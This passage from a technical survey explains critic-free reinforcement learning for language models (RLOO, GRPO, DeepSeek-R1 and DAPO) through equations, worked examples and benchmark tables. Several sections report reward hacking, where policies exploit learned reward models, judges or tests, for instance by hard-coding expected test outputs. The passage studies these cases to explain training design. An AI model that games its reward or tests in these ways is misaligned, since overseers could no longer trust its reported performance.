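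Rounding error alone can have this effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the generation software and the training pass computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, an early case of training-inference mismatch. In Hugging Face's example, single-token ratios deviated from 1 by about 5%, mostly too little to trigger clipping. Over 50 tokens, independent errors of that size would give the whole-answer ratio a standard deviation of about 35%. By a rough calculation, clipping would then remove the gradient from more than a quarter of the answers before the policy had changed at all. In practice, Hugging Face found that RLOO lost the gradient from 20–40% of the batch and PPO from about 3%, though the run that scored 78.7% evidently trained successfully despite the lost gradients. Taking more gradient steps per batch barely changed RLOO's figure, which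 suggests that rounding was the cause.

### Use since 2024

RLOO remains in Hugging Face's library. According to the current documentation, the implementation takes one gradient step per batch by default, so the whole-answer ratio is 1 and the loss reduces to standard REINFORCE. RLOO's use now extends beyond human feedback, and the introductory example trains a small Qwen model on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. Another example is a template for training a 72-billion-parameter model across five machines with eight accelerators each, but it doesn't report a finished run.

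Later methods have adopted RLOO's leave-one-out baseline more widely than the rest of the algorithm. Petrenko and colleagues call it one of the most popular ways to estimate advantages for language models. They describe LOOP, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, as PPO's clipped objective with leave-one-out advantages. Like RLOO, LOOP gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but it computes and clips the importance ratio separately for each token. This allows several updates per batch without multiplying small changes in token probabilities across a whole answer. Petrenko and colleagues used LOOP as one of their comparison methods when training Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps.

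## GRPO from DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

In February 2024, the same month that Ahmadian and colleagues published their case against PPO, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also drops the critic. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used it to train a model that solves maths problems. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. It became far better known a year later, when DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, mostly with automatic checks in place of a reward model.

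### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

Shao and colleagues dropped the critic for two of the reasons given earlier. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train to predict accurately at every token when the only reward comes at the end. Longer answers make this harder. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in Nature, adds that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the final reward.

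GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline. Shao and colleagues thought this suited reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

### One update, step by step

For each question $x$, the current policy samples a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$. A reward model or an automatic check gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

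$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets this advantage. In the earlier example, the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by 0.433 |
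|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the first convention. For a fixed group size, the choice only multiplies all advantages by a constant.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update independent of the reward's scale. A reward model that gave the four answers 10, 0, 0 and 0 would produce the same advantages. Later researchers criticised the division because it also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. If all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then zero, as in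 RLOO, and only the KL term remains.

The advantages then enter PPO's clipped loss. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for the importance ratio of token $t$ in answer $i$, and $|y_i|$ for the answer's length in tokens, GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

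At $\epsilon=0.2$, the clipped term for a token in the correct answer is at most $1.2\times1.73=2.08$. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over each answer's tokens, another choice that later work disputed.

The last term, $D_{i,t}$, is the KL penalty. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so it passes into the advantage estimates of earlier tokens. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, and the advantages depend on the task reward alone. This also keeps the penalty out of the division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise make it stronger for some questions than for others. Shao and colleagues estimate it for each token as

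$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

where both probabilities are those of the sampled token. PPO uses the plain logarithm $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.69 for a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model and −0.69 for one that has become half as likely. GRPO's estimate is 0.19 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, and it is never negative. The two agree on average. Over tokens sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the mean of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1, so the first and last terms cancel and leave the KL divergence. The value is therefore unbiased, though its gradient turned out to be a different matter.

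### How GRPO relates to RLOO

Before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's times a constant, as the previous section noted. The proof takes one line, because the group's average $\bar R$ combines the reward of answer $i$ with the average $b_i$ of the $G-1$ others:

$$\bar R=\frac{R_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

The factor is 0.75 with four answers, 0.94 with 16 and 0.98 with 64. *Le Critique* (2026) concludes that the bias from including an answer's own reward does little harm.

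Dividing by the standard deviation removes the constant factor between RLOO's and GRPO's advantages. Scaling all the advantages in a group scales their standard deviation by the same factor, so either baseline gives the same result. In the example, RLOO's advantages of 1 and −1/3 have a standard deviation of 0.577, and $1/0.577$ is again 1.73. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves in general that standardised RLOO advantages are exactly GRPO's. The important differences between RLOO and GRPO are in other parts of the algorithm.

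| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Critic's prediction at each token | Average of the other answers | Average of the group |
| Scale of the advantage | Set by the rewards, often normalised over the batch | Set by the rewards | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
| Clipping | Token by token | None in the original version | Token by token |
| KL penalty | In the reward, at each token | In the reward, for the whole answer | In the loss, at each token |

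*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to this kind of training, advises starting with plain GRPO and expecting RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind." The algebra supports this for the baseline, but the scaling can matter more because it changes how much each question counts in the update.

### The first results, with a learned reward

DeepSeekMath has 7 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues started from a model trained mainly on code, continued its pretraining on data with a large share of mathematical web pages, and fine-tuned it on 776,000 worked solutions. They then applied GRPO, using about 144,000 questions related to the benchmarks GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens for each question and set the KL coefficient to 0.04.

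DeepSeekMath updated the policy only once after each round of sampling. The importance ratio is 1 during that update, so clipping had no effect. Apart from the scaling, the averaging over tokens and the KL term, the first GRPO run was therefore ordinary REINFORCE with a group baseline, much like RLOO.

GRPO improved both benchmarks, but the earlier stages had contributed much more:

| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
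|---|---|---|
| Code model | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| + maths pretraining | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| + fine-tuning on solutions | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| + GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

The prompts for the first two rows contained worked examples, so the gains between rows are only roughly comparable. On MATH, pretraining added about 24 points, fine-tuning 11 and GRPO 5. GRPO's training questions were all in English, but it also raised scores on two Chinese benchmarks, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%.

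These results show that GRPO works, but not that it works better than PPO, because Shao and colleagues did not train the same model with PPO. They compared GRPO with rejection sampling, which trains the model on only the correct answers as supervised examples, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rejection sampling worked better with fresh answers from the current policy than with answers sampled only from the starting model, and GRPO beat both versions. But the experiment can't separate the effects of two differences between GRPO and rejection sampling. GRPO made bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely, and it used graded scores from a reward model instead of a yes-or-no check.

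The reward model was built on the 7-billion-parameter maths model and trained on labels that came from checking whether answers were correct. For questions with known answers, the researchers could have used the check itself as the reward, as DeepSeek did a year later.

### Rewards for steps, and a moving reward model

A learned reward model can score each step of a solution, which a check on the final answer can't do. Shao and colleagues tried this and called it process supervision. They standardised all the step rewards in a group together, then gave each token the sum of the standardised rewards from its own step onward.

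Suppose one answer has step rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and another has 0.5 and 0.1. The four rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.296, so the standardised rewards are 1.18 and 0.51 for the first answer, and −0.17 and −1.52 for the second. Tokens in the first answer's first step get an advantage of $1.18+0.51=1.69$, and those in its second step get 0.51. In the second answer, the advantages are −1.69 and −1.52. Most of the negative advantage in the second answer's first step comes from the low reward for its second step. In the tests with the small model, rewarding each step worked better than giving a single reward per answer.

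Shao and colleagues also tried an iterative version, because a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers may score a much improved policy's answers inaccurately. After each round, they trained the reward model further on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and made the current policy the new reference model. Scores improved over two rounds, mostly in the first.

DeepSeek gave up process rewards when it trained R1. According to the Nature paper's supplement, the researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether a step was correct. They also found that a learned model for scoring steps is prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward, and that retraining this model complicates the whole training pipeline.

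### From a reward model to a check

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model of December 2024, was trained with GRPO using both kinds of reward. Rules scored maths problems that had a definite answer and programs that came with tests, and a reward model scored everything else. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which followed in January 2025, was trained with rules alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two rewards. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether a program passes its tests. The format reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between a pair of markers.

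Guo and colleagues avoided all learned reward models for R1-Zero, again because of reward hacking and the need for retraining. In the supplement's example of reward hacking, they trained with a reward model for helpfulness, and its scores kept rising while the policy's results on programming problems fell. A rule that compares two numbers avoids the main weakness of the reward models in earlier sections, which gave unreliable scores to unfamiliar text.

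Removing the reward model saves less memory than removing the critic. In the earlier calculation for 7-billion-parameter models, removing the critic leaves a total of 140 GB, and removing the reward model as well lowers it to 126 GB, half of what PPO needs. By the same arithmetic, a critic as large as the policy would need 10.7 terabytes at R1-Zero's size of 671 billion parameters, which is the full memory of about 134 accelerators with 80 GB each.

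Replacing the reward model with checks also weakens the case for the KL penalty, because there is no longer a model that might score unfamiliar text wrongly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the penalty and the reference model it requires, so the policy is the only one of PPO's four models left. Guo and colleagues kept the penalty for R1-Zero but set its coefficient to 0.001, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's value.

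Relying on rewards that a program can check narrows the set of tasks. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that human preferences are subjective, whereas maths and code have answers that a program can verify. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A correct final answer earns full reward even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. The supplement reports that a language model can serve as the checker if it has a reference answer, but that this works best for short answers and less well for essays or open-ended writing.

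### R1-Zero

R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and used a short template to prompt it to reason first and then answer. They deliberately did not ask the model to reflect or to use any particular strategy. They trained it on maths questions, programming tasks, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles.

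| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 671 billion parameters, pretrained only |
| Reward | Learned model | Rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |

In each round, R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers, which the researchers split into 16 batches of 512, training on each batch once. By the last batch, the policy had changed 15 times since it produced the answers, so clipping affected the updates, unlike in DeepSeekMath. Every 400 steps, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy, which let the policy move far from its starting point over the run's 10,400 steps. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 accelerators. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental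 price of $2 per accelerator-hour and excluding the base model.

The main test was AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the first version of the paper, or 77.9% according to the later one. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the easiest three of the five difficulty levels quickly reached 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

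Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model developed without instruction. Part of the pattern may simply be due to a higher limit on answer length. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped, and "wait" became common only after about step 8,000.

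R1-Zero was influential, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who connects it with almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025. The same article misleadingly describes GRPO as having the model score its own attempts. The rules score the attempts, and only the baseline comes from the model's own answers.

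### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The released model, R1, therefore went through four training stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, and then ran GRPO on reasoning problems. In the third stage, they fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 600,000 correct solutions generated by the second-stage model and 200,000 examples of other tasks. Finally, they ran GRPO on all kinds of prompts. The table gives the score after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests.

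| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO on the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | GRPO on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | GRPO on all kinds of prompts | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Each GRPO stage in R1's training mainly improved what its rewards measured. The first added 15 points on AIME and 6 on AlpacaEval. The second added 2 points on AIME and 26 on AlpacaEval, because it brought back learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues used these models only on tasks whose answers could not be checked, and only for the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking.

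The researchers also loosened clipping in the first GRPO stage for R1, setting $\epsilon$ to 10, whereas 0.2 is common in PPO. This allows importance ratios from −9 to 11. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and a token in a good answer has to become more than 11 times as likely before clipping removes its gradient. Guo and colleagues credit this setting with improving GRPO's performance, since a tight limit removes the gradient from many tokens.

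### Algorithm, base model and rewards

R1-Zero's rise on AIME is often taken as a measure of what GRPO can do. DeepSeek's own experiments show how much depends on the model it starts from:

| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Fine-tuning on R1's data | 72.6 |
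| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3 |

After similar training for about 10,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model ended 31 points below R1-Zero. The same model did far better when it learned to imitate 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, without any reinforcement learning of its own. Early attempts with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and these models started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

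Size is only part of the explanation. Qwen2-Math-7B is as small as one of the models that failed, yet it scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. Its pretraining concentrated on maths, which probably made the difference. The model also came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data can't have included that model's answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

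Group baselines are one reason the starting model matters so much. If no answer in a group is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. This falls to 15% when the chance per attempt is 1%, and to below 2% when it is 0.1%. Liu and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and found that all of them could already solve some maths problems when allowed eight attempts.

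They also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 questions from MATH and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and rechecked its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. GRPO seems to have made an existing behavior much more common, but that behavior alone does not explain the higher scores.

A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. A training run that started at 0.0% could gain a great deal just by adapting the model to the template. A similar effect, on a smaller scale, may explain R1-Zero's low starting score.

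The contribution of the rewards is harder to measure, because DeepSeek published no version of R1-Zero trained with a learned reward on the same problems. The failed run with the helpfulness model suggests that thousands of steps of training required a reliable reward, but it doesn't show how well a reward model trained on mathematical correctness, like DeepSeekMath's, would have worked over a run that long.

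Neither DeepSeekMath nor R1-Zero shows that GRPO finds better policies than other algorithms given the same model and rewards, and in DeepSeek's one direct comparison a well-tuned PPO came close to it. GRPO's clearest contribution was practical, in that it let DeepSeek train a 671-billion-parameter policy without training a second network of that size and left fewer settings to tune.

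## DAPO and training on long chains of reasoning

DeepSeek published GRPO's formula and R1-Zero's scores, but other teams had trouble repeating the results. In March 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described their own attempt in *DAPO*. They ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek had trained to 47% on AIME 2024, and reached only 30%. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details. They then changed GRPO in four places, dropped its KL penalty, and reached 50%. ByteDance Seed's *DAPO* project site offers the code, training problems, answer checker and weights for anyone to use.

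### What went wrong with plain GRPO

The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the next-token probabilities are spread, fell quickly. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. As the policy's entropy fell, the answers in some groups became almost identical, which is a serious problem for an algorithm that learns only from differences within a group. The share of prompts that the policy always answered correctly also kept growing, and those prompts contributed nothing to the update.

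Some of the longest answers contained gibberish or repeated words, and GRPO did little to discourage such output. Answers that hit the length limit received a penalty even when the reasoning up to that point was sound.

These problems were hard to detect from training reward, which rose steadily in most runs. Yu and colleagues found that its final level often correlated only weakly with accuracy on validation problems. They relied on answer length, entropy and validation accuracy to judge whether a run was deteriorating.

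In the notation used for GRPO, DAPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)\right],$$

using only groups in which at least one answer is correct and at least one is wrong. The advantage $\hat A_i$ is still the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The formula differs from GRPO's in the two clipping limits, the condition on groups, the averaging over tokens and the missing KL term. The fourth change, a penalty for excessive length, is inside the reward.

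### Clip-higher

At the usual setting of $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the gradient for a token in a good answer once the token's probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.9 can never reach this limit, which would be 1.08, but a token that starts at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore lets likely tokens become nearly certain while holding back unlikely ones, and a new approach to a problem would begin with an unlikely token. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

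DAPO raises the upper limit to $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$, so the token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128. This small difference compounds, because each round of sampling measures the limit from the token's new probability. A token that rose exactly to the limit each time would go from 1% to 50% in 22 rounds at the old setting and 16 at the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let updates push unlikely tokens to zero and shrink the range of answers even further.

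With the higher limit, entropy stopped collapsing and the sampled answers became more varied. DeepSeek had set a much higher limit, with $\epsilon=10$, in R1's first GRPO stage.

### Groups with no gradient

If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in the group receive the same reward with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

For DAPO's groups of 16 the shares are as follows.

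| Chance that one answer is correct | All 16 wrong | All 16 right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| 99% | 0% | 85% | 15% |

At 95% accuracy, only about 287 prompts in a batch of 512 would produce a gradient. The others add zeros to the average, which makes the gradient smaller and noisier relative to its size. This gets worse as the policy improves on its training problems.

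Dynamic sampling generates groups of answers for more prompts than the batch needs, discards any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Every update then uses the same number of informative prompts.

Larger groups would also reduce the waste, but slowly. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on a pool of competition problems. The share of groups with identical rewards was 62% with four answers per prompt, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Most of these groups came from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved, where a few more attempts rarely produce a different reward.

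### Token-level loss

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so every answer counts equally and a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. DAPO takes one average over all the tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. If a group has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, GRPO gives each token in the short answer ten times the weight of a token in the long one, while DAPO gives them the same weight.

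| | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a token in the short answer | 0.0050 | 0.0009 |
| Weight of a token in the long answer | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Share of the short answer as a whole | 50% | 9% |
| Share of the long answer as a whole | 50% | 91% |

Under GRPO, a token in the short answer has ten times the weight of one in the long answer. The policy therefore learns little from each step if the long answer is well reasoned, and each repeated token is penalized only weakly if the answer is mostly repetition. Yu and colleagues attribute an unhealthy rise in both length and entropy to this weighting, and the new averaging brought both under control.

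In practice, the average covers more than one group. The *Recipe* (2025) that two of DAPO's developers wrote for verl, an open-source training library, averages over all the tokens in a minibatch. A prompt that needs long answers therefore counts for more than one that needs short answers, even though the formula above treats groups equally.

### Penalties for overlong answers

DAPO's basic reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. A response cut off at the length limit has no final answer, so by default it gets −1. Yu and colleagues first tried leaving these responses out of the loss, which they call overlong filtering. Training became much more stable and accuracy rose.

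They then designed a penalty that grows gradually and is added to the basic reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[2pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

The maximum length $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applies to the last $L_{\text{cache}}=4{,}096$ of them. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens has no penalty. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty range, so the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 if the answer is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit gets a reward of 0, which is still higher than the reward for any wrong answer.

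### Dropping the KL penalty

Yu and colleagues argue that RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length has to move far. DAPO's rewards also come from checking the final answer, which weakens the case for the KL penalty, as it did for R1-Zero. Without the penalty, the reference model is no longer needed, and removing it reduces the memory total given earlier for 7-billion-parameter models from 126 GB to 112 GB.

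The argument does not always hold, even for tasks with a definite answer. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on visual-spatial questions easily collapsed without the penalty. A coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's, was enough to prevent the collapse. The researchers suggest that the problem may be specific to their task.

Removing the KL penalty is riskier when the reward is learned. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on creative writing, with a reward model that gives each text a single score. The trained model's answers became largely unreadable. It still had the highest score in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark, at 8.87. The researchers' own evaluation model gave it 2.83, against 3.84 for a version trained on pairwise judgements. The GRPO objective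 printed in the paper includes a KL penalty, so the case shows how a learned reward can fail but does not test removing the penalty.

Two studies from 2026 varied the protection directly and got different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared several ways of restraining GRPO when it trains against a reward model. It reports that, with the KL penalty, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 52.8%, while that of a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose only from 12.8% to 16.9%. Regularizing the gradient gave consistently better results than the KL penalty.

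The KL penalty did not help in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. Leaving out the penalty therefore removes a safeguard that sometimes works, but adding it back does not reliably fix a run with a bad reward.

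A program can also game a check, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs of its tests. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy has the same share of cheating among its passing answers as the reference model. By the formula in the first section, this policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Honest and cheating answers that pass the check have the same reward $r$, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If nine in ten of the reference model's passing answers are honest, nine in ten of the optimal policy's will be too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

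This is better than a policy that learns only to cheat, but worse than one that learns to stop. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty suppressed the cheating answers. Raising the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 undid this and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### The ablation

Yu and colleagues trained on about 17,000 maths problems collected from the web and from competition sites. To avoid mistakes in comparing formulas, they had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, the answer to one problem was originally $11-2\sqrt6$. In the rewritten version, the solver is told that the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt n$ and must give $k+m+n$, so the checker only has to match 19.

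Each round used 512 prompts with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers in total, and made 16 gradient updates from them, as R1-Zero's training did. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$. Scores are averages over 32 runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
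| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

The table is good evidence that the changes together beat plain GRPO on this model and these problems, but much weaker evidence about each change alone. The researchers added the changes in a single order, so each gain depends on the changes already made. For example, clip-higher keeps answers varied, which produces more mixed groups, so dynamic sampling might add more without clip-higher. Some gains are also small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and with 960 sampled answers the sampling error of a score can be as large as 1.6 points, so the one-point gain from token-level loss could be chance.

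The developers' own later runs divide the credit differently:

| Version | Paper | verl rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Without token-level loss or dynamic sampling | 41 | 44 |
| Without dynamic sampling | 42 | 50 |
| Full DAPO | 50 | 52 |

Dynamic sampling added 8 points in the paper but 2 in the reruns, whereas token-level loss added 1 point in the paper and 6 in the reruns. The rerun that scored 44 used different accelerators and an older version of the software, which may explain part of its shortfall. verl also reports that most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering, because it overlaps with the gradual penalty. The rows are therefore not strictly cumulative. Independent researchers later tested DAPO's parts separately.

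The comparison with DeepSeek is even looser. DAPO passed DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps, but the two teams used different training problems. A training step can also require more sampling when the algorithm discards some of its answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that results with dynamic sampling are usually reported in learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps can be several times as large, for example five times.

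### The cost of discarding groups

If a share $f$ of all groups is uniform, filling a batch takes $1/(1-f)$ times as many answers, or 1.8 times at 44% and 20 times at 95%. verl's example configuration generates answers for 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512. If too few groups are mixed, it samples another 1,536 prompts, and it stops with an error if the batch is still not full after ten rounds.

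Yu and colleagues reply that the extra answers need not take much more time. When all accelerators wait for a round of answers to finish, the few longest answers determine how long the round takes, and the accelerators can generate many more short ones in that time. They found that DAPO reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling because it needed fewer steps.

That reply holds as long as one round fills the batch. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which trains a model to write hardware designs, the time per step jumped at about step 150, when a single round no longer produced enough mixed groups. The researchers then adjusted the number of prompts per round as needed, which made training 1.44 times as fast after that point and 1.25 times as fast overall. Reported overheads vary widely. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) describes generating three to nine times as many answers as a batch needed,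 while *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that each step took over 25% more time, without a guaranteed gain in accuracy.

The worst case is *Writing-Zero*, in which Jia and colleagues used dynamic sampling to train a judge model that compares pieces of writing. Late in the run, dynamic sampling was discarding over 95% of the prompts, and they had to stop before the judge's accuracy had clearly levelled off.

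Part of the waste is easy to avoid. When a round yields more mixed groups than the batch needs, standard DAPO throws away the surplus along with the uniform groups. The Confucius3-Math team saved the surplus for the next batch. The policy had changed slightly by then, but correcting for this with importance ratios made little difference. Another option is to drop uniform groups without replacing them, but the batch then shrinks. At the last recorded step of two such runs in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), only 432 of 1,152 answers remained in one run and 240 in the other.

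Koyluoglu tried to predict which prompts would give mixed groups before generating any answers. The method sorts problems by how often the untrained model solves them, then keeps updating its estimate of which difficulty levels currently produce the most varied rewards. The comparison used eight prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and measured accuracy on problems outside the training set:

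| Choice of prompts | Answers generated per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 64 | 40.2% |
| Prediction before sampling | 64 | 42.3% |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | 137 | 42.5% |

DAPO discarded half of its groups and needed 2.1 times as many answers as the predictive method to reach about the same accuracy. The extra answers did help, since uniform sampling with 128 answers per step reached at most 41.6%, no matter how Koyluoglu divided them between prompts and attempts.

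Filling a batch with mixed groups evidently doesn't guarantee better learning, which complicates the usual explanation for why such methods help. Across ten ways of dividing the batch, the share of uniform groups that prediction removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points where prediction removed 96% of these groups and by 2.1 points where it removed 57%.

### The hard prompts left behind

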